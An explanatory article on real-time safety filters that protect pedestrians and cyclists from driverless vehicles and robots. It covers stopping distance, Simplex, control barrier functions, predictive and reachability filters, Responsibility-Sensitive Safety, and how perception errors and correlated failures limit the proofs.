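# Protecting pedestrians and cyclists from autonomous vehicles and robots: what real-time safety filters can and cannot do

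## How a driverless vehicle decides, and where a filter can act

A driverless vehicle is controlled by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all of the driving while it is on. The ADS reads cameras and other sensors many times a second and uses the readings to steer, accelerate and brake. The commercial fleet is still small. It more than doubled during 2025, to about 8,000 robotaxis in roughly 20 cities, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). By March 2026 people in more than 20 cities could pay for a ride with no safety driver on board.

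These vehicles share the street with vulnerable road users, meaning people such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists who have no vehicle body, seat belt or airbags to protect them. Their safety depends heavily on what the vehicle does in the last seconds before a collision. One safeguard engineers use in those seconds is a safety filter, a run-time check that passes, alters or replaces a planned movement before it reaches the brakes, steering or motors.

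Many cars that steer themselves are not driverless. SAE International, an engineering body whose scale US and UN regulators have adopted, sorts driving automation into six levels according to what the human must do. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (SAE International, 2021) classes Levels 0 to 2 as driver support, such as automatic emergency braking or lane centring, and says the human is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". At Levels 3 to 5 the system drives. A Level 3 system can require the human to take over, but Level 4 and 5 systems never do. If a Level 2 car fails to detect a pedestrian, an attentive driver may still brake. From Level 3 upwards, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021) makes crash avoidance part of the automated driving system itself. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert,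 2026) reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, calls the hope of developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit", though Waymo is describing a rival's strategy.

An ADS also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the mathematics behind such filters, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) apply the same idea to safety guarantees. A guarantee covers a stated class of failures and holds only under stated conditions, which can include how nearby people behave. Regulators can narrow the domain further. California's 2026 rules let the state restrict where, how fast or in what weather a fleet drives, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

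### One decision, step by step

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 mph past a row of parked vans when a pedestrian steps out between two of them. A modular system, in which separate programs do separate jobs, responds in five steps: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*).

The vehicle first senses its surroundings. Cameras record colour and texture, lidar measures distance with laser light, and radar measures range and speed even in bad weather. Software then combines the readings so that one sensor can make up for another's weakness. A check at this stage can look for a dead sensor, a dirty lens or an outdated frame, but it cannot reveal a pedestrian who is still hidden behind the van.

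Perception software turns the readings into objects. It detects the pedestrian, then tracks them from frame to frame to estimate position and velocity. Kapse notes that it typically passes on only a box and a class label, without the surrounding scene that might have helped the later steps. A check at this stage can compare what two sensors detect, flag an object that was present a tenth of a second ago and has vanished, or measure how uncertain the software is. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes tests that switch the vehicle to a more cautious mode when the software is uncertain or the input is unfamiliar.

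*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes prediction as forecasting where everyone will be over the next several seconds. A pedestrian may carry on, freeze or jump back. A cautious check can treat every spot the pedestrian could reach as occupied, rather than rely on the most likely forecast, but beside a busy pavement that would soon leave the car nowhere to go.

The planner then chooses how the vehicle will move over the next few seconds. Its output is a trajectory, which is a path and the speed at each point along it. This is a convenient place for a filter because the plan is explicit and the car has not yet acted on it. Guan and colleagues describe monitors that reject a trajectory if it leaves the drivable area, breaks the speed limit or brings the time to collision below a threshold.

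Control, the last step, converts the trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. A filter at this level checks one command at a time. It can use control barrier functions, a mathematical method of limiting each command so that the machine stays within a safe region. An emergency braking module can also operate at this level.

An error at one stage of this chain can cause errors at later stages. In Kapse's example, the vehicle misreads a traffic light, plans the wrong path and then collides. Such errors also limit the filter, because it can only check a trajectory against a model of the street. If it uses the planner's model and a pedestrian is missing from that model, the dangerous plan passes the check. Engineers can give the filter its own sensors and detection software, but these make errors too, including false interventions, which are commands to brake or swerve when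 there is no danger.

In the standard arrangement, the filter sits between the main controller and the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) divides the filter into a monitor, which checks the machine's state and the proposed command, and a backup controller, a simpler controller or stored manoeuvre that takes over when the filter rejects a plan. The paper opens with an F-16 fighter whose student pilot passed out in a turn in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

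That worked without anyone having to prove anything about the pilot, which is why the approach is appealing for driverless cars. Engineers can verify a small monitor and a simple backup however complicated the planner is, and they don't have to repeat the work each time the planner changes. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the filter is meant to raise confidence in a system, and that engineers still need separate grounds for some confidence in the main controller.

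### What an end-to-end model removes

An end-to-end model is one neural network that developers train as a whole to turn sensor data into driving movements. The simplest versions produce no list of objects and no forecast, so a filter has neither to check. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of a network that takes in a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command, and outputs an action.

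Few current designs are that bare. Guan and colleagues find that many influential ones keep object lists, occupancy maps (which parts of the road are taken) and sometimes safety filters. They consider these designs end-to-end because all of the learning serves the final plan. Other networks produce detections or depth estimates as side tasks. Engineers can inspect these outputs, but that only partly restores the lost check. A network can detect a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path that hits them. Guan and colleagues say more generally that a correct intermediate result does not guarantee a safe action, and that faults are harder to locate when developers have trained everything jointly.

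In any design, an engineer can still test the sensor data going in and the trajectory or command coming out. Guan and colleagues treat the best position for the check as an open research question. A filter that acts only after the network has produced a trajectory may prevent a collision without improving the reasoning behind that trajectory. Building the filter into training can improve the planner, but the result may be harder to certify. Strictness matters too, since a very conservative monitor leaves the car stuck in traffic and a lax one catches little. Guan and colleagues ask researchers to report what triggers a filter, how often it intervenes and how that affects the car's progress, which seems the minimum a reader would need to judge a filter.

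### Why a car cannot refuse

Chatbots also have filters, and comparing them with a vehicle's is useful mostly for showing how the two differ. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways Amazon's cloud service can filter a reply as the model writes it. By default, the service holds back each chunk of text until it has scanned it. In the other mode, it sends text immediately and scans in the background, so a reader may see something inappropriate before the filter blocks it.

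*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a filter that scores a language model's reply token by token (a token is a word or part of one). It stops the reply when one token reaches a 0.975 probability of harm, or when two in a row reach 0.70. The thresholds are a compromise between cutting off a reply that would have stayed harmless and stopping a harmful one after the reader has already seen the harmful part. A car's filter can make the same two errors, by braking for someone who was only waiting at the kerb or by waiting for certainty and braking too late.

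A chatbot's operator can end a reply, replace it with safe text or send it to a human reviewer, and a pause only makes the reader wait a moment. A car has no such neutral output. If the filter blocks a command and supplies no other, a car at 25 mph keeps covering about 11 metres every second. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue against filters that only flag and block, because a system that refuses to steer as it approaches an obstacle at speed can cause a crash by doing nothing. They trained a monitor and a recovery policy together on the consequences of actions. The combination did better than flag-and-block filters on both safety and task performance in driving, online shopping and driver assistance, but all the tests were simulated.

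Braking is usually the best single response to a pedestrian ahead, but Guan and colleagues warn that emergency braking that triggers too often creates a risk of rear-end crashes. The backup controller therefore needs to have a manoeuvre that suits the situation ready before the filter rejects the plan.

### Stopping distance

A car that has not hit anything may already be past saving. Hobbs and colleagues picture one two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. It has broken no rule about collisions so far, yet no command to the brakes or steering will help. A filter has to act earlier, while the backup can still succeed, and for a car that brakes in a straight line the stopping distance gives the latest point:

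distance = speed × latency + speed² / (2 × braking)

Latency is the time from an event to the machine's first physical response, and the car keeps its initial speed during that time. The second term is the distance the car needs to stop after the brakes engage, if it slows at a constant rate. The figures below assume a latency of 0.3 seconds and braking of 7 metres per second squared, with speeds converted to metres per second.

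| Speed | Distance before braking starts | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 2.3 m | 4.1 m | 6.4 m |
| 25 mph | 3.4 m | 8.9 m | 12.3 m |
| 40 mph | 5.4 m | 22.8 m | 28.2 m |

The latency is a plausible assumption, not a measurement of any robotaxi. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports 277 milliseconds for the software of a student team's driverless racing car, compared with typical reaction times of 600 to 700 milliseconds for human drivers. The braking rate is also an assumption and would be lower on a wet or icy road.

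Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, slowing down often shortens the stopping distance more than computing faster does. At 25 mph, cutting latency from 0.3 to 0.1 seconds shortens it by 2.2 metres, while dropping to 20 mph shortens it by 3.9 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph, even a filter that works perfectly cannot prevent contact by braking, but it can reduce the impact speed to about 13 mph.

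A decision that comes too late is therefore wrong, and large models are slow. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *SWIFT* that the stronger driving models that also learn to predict how a scene will unfold take 340 to 790 milliseconds to make a decision. At 25 mph, a vehicle travels nearly 9 metres in 790 milliseconds. Their own system runs the slow predictive model in the background while a smaller model processes the newest camera images at every step, which cut the decision time to about 110 milliseconds in one simulated test. The predictive model's output is then 1.0 to 1.9 seconds old, so the system has to rely on the newest images to detect anyone who has just stepped out.

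*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested how added delay affects driving models in simulation. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the simulated cars completed over 90% of routes. At 200 milliseconds, they completed under 10% and collided in 83 to 100%. The sharp drop began at about 150 milliseconds, but that threshold is specific to the models and simulator tested and may not hold for a real vehicle.

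Delay also rules out relying on a remote human in an emergency. As Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* notes, SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which a distant person gives the vehicle information or advice while the ADS goes on driving, from remote driving, in which that person steers and brakes. A remote driver has to wait for the video to arrive, react to it, and wait again for the command to reach the vehicle. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) measures the delay in both directions over commercial 4G and 5G networks. Even with no network delay, a vehicle at 25 mph travels about 7 metres during an ordinary human reaction time. Remote assistance suits slower problems, such as how a stopped car should get past a blocked lane.

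## What a safety filter can be proved to do

The stopping-distance formula gives the last moment at which one car can brake for one obstacle. Proofs about safety filters extend that idea to every moment of a drive. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the machine, then sorts its possible states (its position, speed and so on) by whether it can still avoid a collision. Some states are collisions, and others make one unavoidable, as when a speeding car is two feet from a wall. The remaining states make up the safe set, where at least one manoeuvre will keep the machine from ever colliding. A filter that never lets the machine leave the safe set prevents every collision that the model describes.

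### Monitor, backup and a rule for stepping in

Hsu and colleagues show that the main kinds of filter all rely on a monitor and a backup controller, but differ in how they intervene. Some switch to the backup when a command fails the monitor's test, and others make the smallest correction they can to the command. The test checks only whether the backup could still keep the machine safe after the command, not whether the command is good driving.

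This is enough for a proof by induction. Suppose the backup works from the machine's present state. The filter passes a command only if the backup will also work from the state that follows. Otherwise the filter uses the backup, which works by assumption. Either way, the backup works from the machine's next state, and the argument repeats. The backup may never run, since the filter only has to keep it available.

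Take a car that travels at speed v straight towards a stationary pedestrian at distance d, with brakes that can slow it at a rate of at most b. An emergency stop uses up v²/(2b) of the distance and leaves a reserve of

h = d − v²/(2b)

The safe set contains every combination of speed and distance for which h is zero or more. At 10 m/s (about 22 mph), with braking of 7 m/s², the car needs 7.1 metres to stop. That leaves 12.9 metres to spare when the pedestrian is 20 metres away, 4.9 metres at 12 metres, and none at 7.1 metres. These figures leave out latency, and a 0.3-second delay would add 3 metres to the stopping distance. Hobbs and colleagues analyse the same problem with a wall instead of a pedestrian, in units where b equals 1.

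### The Simplex architecture

In a 2001 paper, the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simpler one that they can (Crenshaw 2008). Foo summarises the reasoning in a set of slides on Sha's paper, titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Splitting effort among several versions of a program can raise or lower reliability, depending on how they fit together. A simple, reliable core that handles the critical functions matters more.

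In each control cycle, the filter predicts where the planner's command would put the machine one cycle later. If that state is in the safe set, the filter passes the command; otherwise it switches to the backup. Suppose the planner in the example holds 10 m/s and the filter runs ten times a second. The filter passes every command until the pedestrian is 8 metres away. One more cycle would bring the car to 7 metres, too close to stop in time, so the filter applies full braking and the car stops about 0.9 metres short of the pedestrian.

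The theorem states that a machine which starts in the safe set never leaves it, provided that the backup keeps the machine inside that set and the one-cycle prediction is correct. The guarantee is more useful when the set is larger. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that overestimating the recoverable region is unsafe, while underestimating it makes the system switch to the backup too early. If engineers could guarantee only 5 m/s² of braking, the car in the example would have to brake at 10 metres instead of 8. Simplex is attractive because its check is fast, taking 0.028 milliseconds on average in Jäger and colleagues' version.

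Simply switching between the planner and the backup can make the ride jerky. Suppose the filter returns control as soon as the planner's command passes the check again, and the planner keeps commanding the car's current speed. The filter brakes for 0.3 seconds, which slows the car to 7.9 m/s. It then accepts one cycle at that speed, so the brakes release for 0.1 seconds before coming on again. Engineers can prevent this repeated switching, called chatter, by latching the switch so that the backup stays in control until the car stops or meets another release condition.

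Designers also have to choose how late the filter should take over. For the F-16 ground-avoidance system, Hobbs and colleagues report that the requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived towards the ground and recovered when they reached the limit of their comfort. Engineers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

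### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets the filter correct a command gradually, well before the last moment. The function in the worked example is h, the reserve of distance. The filter limits how fast the reserve may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The constant α determines how fast the car may use up its reserve, h. With α = 1 per second, a car with 10 metres in reserve may use it up at no more than 10 metres per second, and a car with 1 metre in reserve at no more than 1 metre per second. The permitted rate falls to zero along with the reserve, so h can approach zero but never become negative.

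To turn this into a limit on the commanded acceleration a, note that d shrinks at rate v and that v changes at rate a. The reserve therefore changes at the rate −v − va/b. Putting that into the condition gives

−v − va/b ≥ −αh

and rearranging it gives

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

The results for a car at 10 m/s, with b = 7 m/s² and α = 1 per second, are as follows.

| Distance to pedestrian | Reserve h | Highest acceleration the filter permits |
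|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 12.9 m | +2.0 m/s² |
| 17.1 m | 10.0 m | 0 |
| 12 m | 4.9 m | −3.6 m/s² |
| 7.1 m | 0 | −7.0 m/s² (full braking) |
| 5 m | −2.1 m | −8.5 m/s² (more than the brakes can deliver) |

A command below the limit passes unchanged. If the planner holds its speed, the filter starts slowing the car gently at 17.1 metres, whereas the Simplex filter did nothing until 8 metres and then braked fully. The slowing starts at 27.1 metres with α = 0.5 and at 12.1 metres with α = 2. A real car also steers, so the filter must adjust several numbers at once. In each cycle, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the planner's.

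The proof requires that obeying the limit keeps h from going negative, which follows from how the limit was built, and that the machine can always obey it. The car in the example can, because the formula never requires braking harder than b when h is zero or more. But if the car first detects the pedestrian at 5 metres, it is already outside the safe set and the theorem does not apply. The best remaining command is full braking, and the car still hits the pedestrian at √(10² − 2 × 7 × 5), or about 5.5 m/s (12 mph).

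The hard part is finding a function for which the second fact holds. Suppose an engineer ignored braking distance and required only that the speed in metres per second never exceed the distance in metres. A car doing 20 m/s at 20 metres would satisfy the rule, although it needs 28.6 metres to stop. To keep satisfying it, the car would have to brake at 20 m/s², nearly three times as hard as its brakes allow. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) calls a function like this a candidate. According to the paper, engineers often use candidates because no general method produces a valid function for a machine with limited brakes and steering. In dense traffic, the optimisation problem can then have no solution, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

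Xu and colleagues address this problem by measuring the safety margin along a complete predicted stop, in which every vehicle brakes to a standstill on its route. The h in the worked example is also valid because it includes the braking distance. Their theorem assumes that vehicles move exactly as modelled at each time step, that collisions are avoidable at the start, and that they remain avoidable when a new vehicle appears. It also assumes that all the vehicles cooperate and exchange their positions and routes without delay. A fleet of connected cars might be able to do this, but pedestrians don't transmit their positions or routes.

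Researchers disagree about how smoothly these filters act. Hobbs and colleagues say barrier filters eliminate chatter, while Jäger and colleagues list chatter among the filters' faults. The worked example suggests how both can be right. With perfect measurements, the limit changes gradually. But the formula divides by speed, so errors in distance have a larger effect when the car is slow. A 0.1-metre error moves the limit by 0.07 m/s² at 10 m/s and by 0.7 m/s² at 1 m/s, so noisy distance readings could make a slow car jerk.

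### Predictive filters with a stored fail-safe trajectory

A predictive filter plans several seconds ahead and always keeps an escape plan ready. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff allow a vehicle to execute only trajectories the filter has verified. The planner proposes a comfortable trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do. The filter then checks that trajectory against every movement other road users could legally make, finds the last point from which the vehicle could still escape, and attaches an emergency manoeuvre there.

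Suppose the car in the example is 20 metres from the pedestrian, and its planner proposes holding 10 m/s for three seconds because it predicts that the pedestrian will have moved away by then. The filter can accept the first 1.29 seconds, which cover 12.9 metres, and attach a full stop that takes 1.43 seconds and covers the remaining 7.1 metres. The car then follows the combined trajectory. If the pedestrian moves, a later check will clear a longer stretch. If they stay where they are, the car carries out the stored stop and halts just in time, though an actual design would add a margin.

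If a predictive filter's computer is too slow to find a new trajectory in time, the car can continue along the last one that passed the safety check. It makes less progress, but the safety guarantee still holds. By contrast, a barrier filter that finds no solution has no proven command to issue. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, engineers also do not need to verify the program that proposes escape plans. It could be a neural network, because a bad plan fails the check and the car keeps following the previous one.

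*gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) proves that a check over a few seconds can guarantee safety for all future time. The filter simulates the machine following the planner's trajectory and then switching to a backup controller. It picks the latest switching time for which the simulated path stays in free space and ends in a backup set, a group of states in which the backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For a car, this usually means being stopped in a suitable place. If a drone tracing the edge of a wildfire hovered, the fire would reach it, so its backup controller flies it directly away from the fire, faster than the fire can spread. The proof allows for bounded disturbances and bounded errors in the machine's estimate of its own state. It assumes that a backup set exists and that all the space the sensors report as free is free.

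Pek and Althoff's guarantee depends on a similar condition, that the vehicle detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view. The theorem rules out collisions only when other people move legally, so after a crash the developer could show that someone else had broken the rules. The prediction method adjusts when it observes a road user breaking the rules, but a pedestrian who crosses unlawfully and without warning may still be outside the guarantee.

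### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes where a system could go. Its most complete form, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, models safety as a pursuit game between two players. The first controls the vehicle and tries to avoid a collision, while the second controls everything uncertain and tries to cause one. A computer works backwards from the collisions and assigns each state a value, which is negative if the second player can force a crash. The states with a value of zero or more form the largest possible safe set. Hsu and colleagues show that a filter built on these values is the least restrictive possible, because it overrides only commands that could let the vehicle leave this set.

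For a stationary pedestrian, the largest safe set is h ≥ 0, which the Simplex filter already used. If the pedestrian in the game can walk towards the car at up to 1.5 m/s, they could cover 2.1 metres during the 1.43 seconds of braking, which raises the distance the car needs from 7.1 to 9.3 metres. The engineer then also has to define failure as contact while the car is moving, because a pedestrian can always walk into a stopped car.

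The theorem guarantees safety against every disturbance within the stated bounds, from every state where safety is achievable. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. A common model of a single car already uses five (two for position, then heading, speed and steering angle). Each pedestrian adds four if the model includes velocity as well as position. A pavement with several people on it therefore has far too many variables for the exact method.

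Many engineers therefore approximate with forward reachable sets, which contain every state that the vehicle or another road user could be in at each future moment, and reject a plan if the sets overlap. The computer has to enclose a curved set in a simpler shape at every step, and the excess builds up, which is called the wrapping effect. An overestimate is safe in itself, but it can make a harmless plan look dangerous. Jäger and colleagues add that guaranteeing an answer within each control cycle is a major difficulty on the small computers that robots carry. Neural networks can estimate the values of the pursuit game for larger systems, but they provide no guarantee by themselves, so a run-time check has to supply it.

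Even an exact method can be so cautious that it leaves the machine no permitted move, which researchers call the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues recall early driverless prototypes that took the off-ramp when they could not find a provably safe merge onto a moderately busy motorway. One way to make the filter less cautious is to accept a small probability of failure. The guarantee then allows some crashes even when every assumption holds, and these will tend to occur in rare situations that the statistics cover poorly.

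### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) deals with the same excess of caution by limiting what a vehicle must expect of others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They point out that no car can be absolutely safe, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it, and banning such situations would keep the car off the road. RSS aims instead to ensure that the car never causes a crash and can compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. It expresses five common-sense rules mathematically, including not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is poor.

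The first of these becomes a minimum distance between a rear car at speed v and a front car at speed u:

minimum distance = vρ + ½Aρ² + (v + ρA)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The formula assumes the worst case within these limits. During its response time ρ, the rear car has not reacted and may be accelerating at up to A. The first two terms give the distance it covers in that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the third term is its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached. Meanwhile, the front car has been braking as hard as B, and the last term subtracts the distance it covers before stopping.

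With v = 10 m/s, ρ = 0.3 seconds, A = 2 m/s² and b = 7 m/s², the minimum distance to a stationary obstacle is 11.1 metres. If ρ is zero, the minimum is 7.1 metres, as in the worked example. With ρ at 0.3 seconds again, the minimum distance behind a car that is also travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at no more than 8 m/s² is 4.9 metres.

When the distance becomes too short, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b once the response time is over, and stay put if it has already stopped. RSS calls this the proper response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which does this never hits the car in front. They extend the argument to several lanes and conclude that there would be no collisions if everyone on the road met the assumptions and responded properly. RSS also requires a car to take evasive action when another road user has behaved improperly, if it can escape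 without causing a second crash.

The guarantee depends on the assumed values. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 1.25 metres less than the formula allowed for, and in the worst case the rear car hits it. Assuming very hard braking would avoid this error, but the rear car would then have to treat every moving car as if it were parked, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. The IEEE 2846 standard, published in 2022, sets out the kinds of assumption that safety models should make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, but does not set their values.

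A stationary pedestrian has no braking distance, so B drops out of the formula. The difficult assumption is then how far and how fast the person might move. The model has further rules for pedestrians and for blocked views, but the proofs most often cited concern cars in lanes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, works through a scenario with two vehicles in one lane and no pedestrians. It also warns that proper responses can reduce comfort and increase fuel use.

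Pek and Althoff object that RSS cannot give strong guarantees because it assumes that other road users follow common-sense rules, which they may not. The criticism is fair, but Pek and Althoff's own theorem assumes that other road users behave legally. Both methods give up some protection against badly behaved road users so that the car can make progress.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the distance rule with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about systems combining software with physical motion. Their proof uses a condition that holds throughout the drive: if both cars braked now, the rear car at its gentlest permitted rate and the front car at its hardest, the rear car would stop behind the front one. If a stationary pedestrian takes the place of the front car, this is the earlier condition h ≥ 0. They showed that the condition is true at the start,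 that every permitted action keeps it true, and that it rules out a collision.

They also derived monitors that check during the drive whether the proof still applies. Each monitor tests whether the model allows the change between two successive measurements. If the car in the example brakes fully for 0.1 seconds, its speed should fall from 10 to 9.3 m/s. A reading of 9.5 m/s would mean that the brakes were delivering only 5 m/s², perhaps because the road was wet, and that the proof no longer applied. Such a monitor detects a failed assumption only after the failure, and by then the car may not have enough road left to stop.

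### What each theorem needs

All five families of safety filters need a model that matches the machine, and the machine must start inside the safe set. Their guarantees and other requirements differ.

| Family | Guarantee | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The machine stays where the backup can recover it | Engineers have verified the backup and the region it can recover from |
| Control barrier function | The safety margin h never falls below zero | Some command within the machine's limits always satisfies the condition, and the computer finds it in every cycle |
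| Predictive filter | The machine always has a verified trajectory that ends in a safe state | A safe end state exists, space reported as free is free, and others stay within the predicted movements |
| Reachability | No disturbance within the stated bounds can cause a collision | The bounds are true, and the model is small enough to solve or the approximation errs on the side of caution |
| RSS | The car does not hit the vehicle in front | The vehicle in front brakes no harder than assumed and does not reverse, and the car responds and brakes as specified |

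Small errors in the conditions can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the filter in the worked example brakes fully at what it calculates to be the last possible moment, 7.1 metres from the pedestrian. If the sensors overestimated the distance by one metre, the car hits the pedestrian at 3.7 m/s. A command that arrives a tenth of a second late has the same effect, because the car covers one metre in that time. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver 5 m/s² instead of 7, the impact speed is 5.3 m/s.

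Engineers can protect the proof against such errors if they know how large the errors can be. They subtract the largest possible distance error from d, add the distance travelled during the longest delay to the stopping distance, and assume the weakest braking they expect. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general version, in which the filter accepts a command only if it is safe for every disturbance in a bounded set. These allowances make the filter intervene earlier. Allowing for the wet road alone raises the minimum distance from 7.1 to 10 metres. Engineers can measure a bound on the error for brakes, but it is much harder to give one for a camera that may miss a person entirely.

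### Why the planner can be as complicated as you like

None of the conditions in the table depends on the planner. In the worked example, the limit on acceleration depends on d, v, b and α, and it is the same whether the command comes from ten lines of code or from a neural network with billions of parameters. The same limit would apply to a planner that always accelerated towards pedestrians. Hsu and colleagues state this as a general theorem: if the backup passes the monitor's test at the start, and the filter never lets through a command that fails the test when the backup would pass, the system stays safe with any planner. Strauss and Mitsch reach the same result with a proof that covers every acceleration within the permitted range, and so applies to any controller that keeps to that range.

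The main argument for filters is that a proof about the filter still holds when the planning software changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving and argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that through test driving would take about 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and changing one line of the planning software would in principle oblige the developer to start again.

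Using a filter shifts verification to the monitor, the backup and the code that connects them. Hobbs and colleagues ask who checks the checker, since a second filter watching the first would also need checking. Engineers can keep these parts small and carry the proof through to the software that runs. Strauss and Mitsch did the latter by translating their verified model into Python with a compiler that preserves the safety proof. But every filter described here takes its values of d and v from sensors and perception software, which are large and complex.

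## What the proofs leave out on a real street

If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the filter won't brake for them. The theorem is still true, but its guarantee covers only the people the software detects.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) shows how much safety depends on perception. In the CARLA driving simulator, a car completed all 54 test scenarios safely when its controllers received exact positions. When the same controllers relied on learned perception software, 45 runs ended unsafely, for example because the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The researchers then added a run-time correction that uses recorded perception errors to work out which true situations could have produced each reading. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe. In the other 12, the errors were unlike those in the recordings, so the theorem behind the correction did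 not apply.

Perception software often detects a missed object a moment later, but that can be too late. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, model how long a car overlooks a hazard. For fast driving between junctions, they use an average of 0.8 seconds before the car either detects the hazard or crashes. At 15 m/s, the lowest speed they count as fast, the car covers 12 metres in that time.

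Combining several kinds of sensor does not always help. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists faults that defeat this backup. A frozen or late frame corrupts the data before the software combines it, and a calibration error can put objects in the wrong place while every sensor still appears to work normally. People can also deceive sensors deliberately.

### Errors that the planner and the checker share

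Suppose a planner produces one unsafe plan per 10,000 hours of driving, and a checker misses one unsafe plan in 100. If their errors are independent, one unsafe plan gets through per million hours, a 100-fold reduction.

Now suppose that a tenth of the unsafe plans come from perception errors that the planner and the checker share, such as a pedestrian that both missed. In a million hours, the planner produces 100 unsafe plans. The checker misses all 10 that come from shared errors and about one of the other 90. About 11 unsafe plans get through, roughly a ninth as many as without the checker.

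| Share of unsafe plans that come from shared errors | Unsafe plans that get through in a million hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100-fold |
| 1% | 2 | 50-fold |
| 10% | 11 | 9-fold |
| 50% | 51 | 2-fold |

Improving the checker in other ways barely changes this. If it missed only one in 1,000 of the plans that don't involve a shared error, the gain in the 10% row would rise from 9.2 to 9.9.

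The percentages are illustrations, but experiments give good reason to doubt the first row. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 study by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without communicating. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Neural networks behave similarly. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic trained networks to classify small images and varied the training data, the design and the starting weights. The errors of even the most different networks had a correlation close to 0.60. If two such networks are each wrong on one image in 100, both are wrong on about one in 166, compared with one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. The second network is right on only about 40% of the images the first gets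 wrong. Giving the networks data from different simulated sensors reduced the correlation more, but did not make their errors independent. These were preliminary tests on simple images such as handwritten characters, so the figure may not apply to pedestrians.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) shows that voting among detectors cannot recover an object that all of them miss. In one example, two detectors process a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detect the person, one detects the bicycle and neither detects the dog. A well-chosen voting rule can keep the bicycle, but no rule can add the dog. The same limit applies to the monitor in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), which requires a majority of independent perception systems to confirm each object near the car. The monitor can reveal when the systems disagree, but it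 cannot detect a pedestrian they all miss.

A better remedy is to give the filter a different method of detection. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, leave normal driving to neural networks and add a lidar check that uses only geometry. The check separates points on the ground from points above it. It doesn't need to tell a pedestrian from a bin, since the car should hit neither. Because the method involves no training, the researchers could calculate how tall an object must be for the check to be certain of detecting it at a given distance. That distance, D, sets a speed limit, which is the stopping-distance formula solved for speed:

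maximum speed = √((b × latency)² + 2bD) − b × latency

If the check detects something in the car's way that the main software has missed, the car brakes. In the simulation, the car's speed limit was 17.7 m/s (about 40 mph) for an object 0.75 metres high, with braking of 7.5 m/s² and a latency of 0.01 seconds. With a latency of 0.3 seconds, the limit would be about 15.7 m/s (35 mph).

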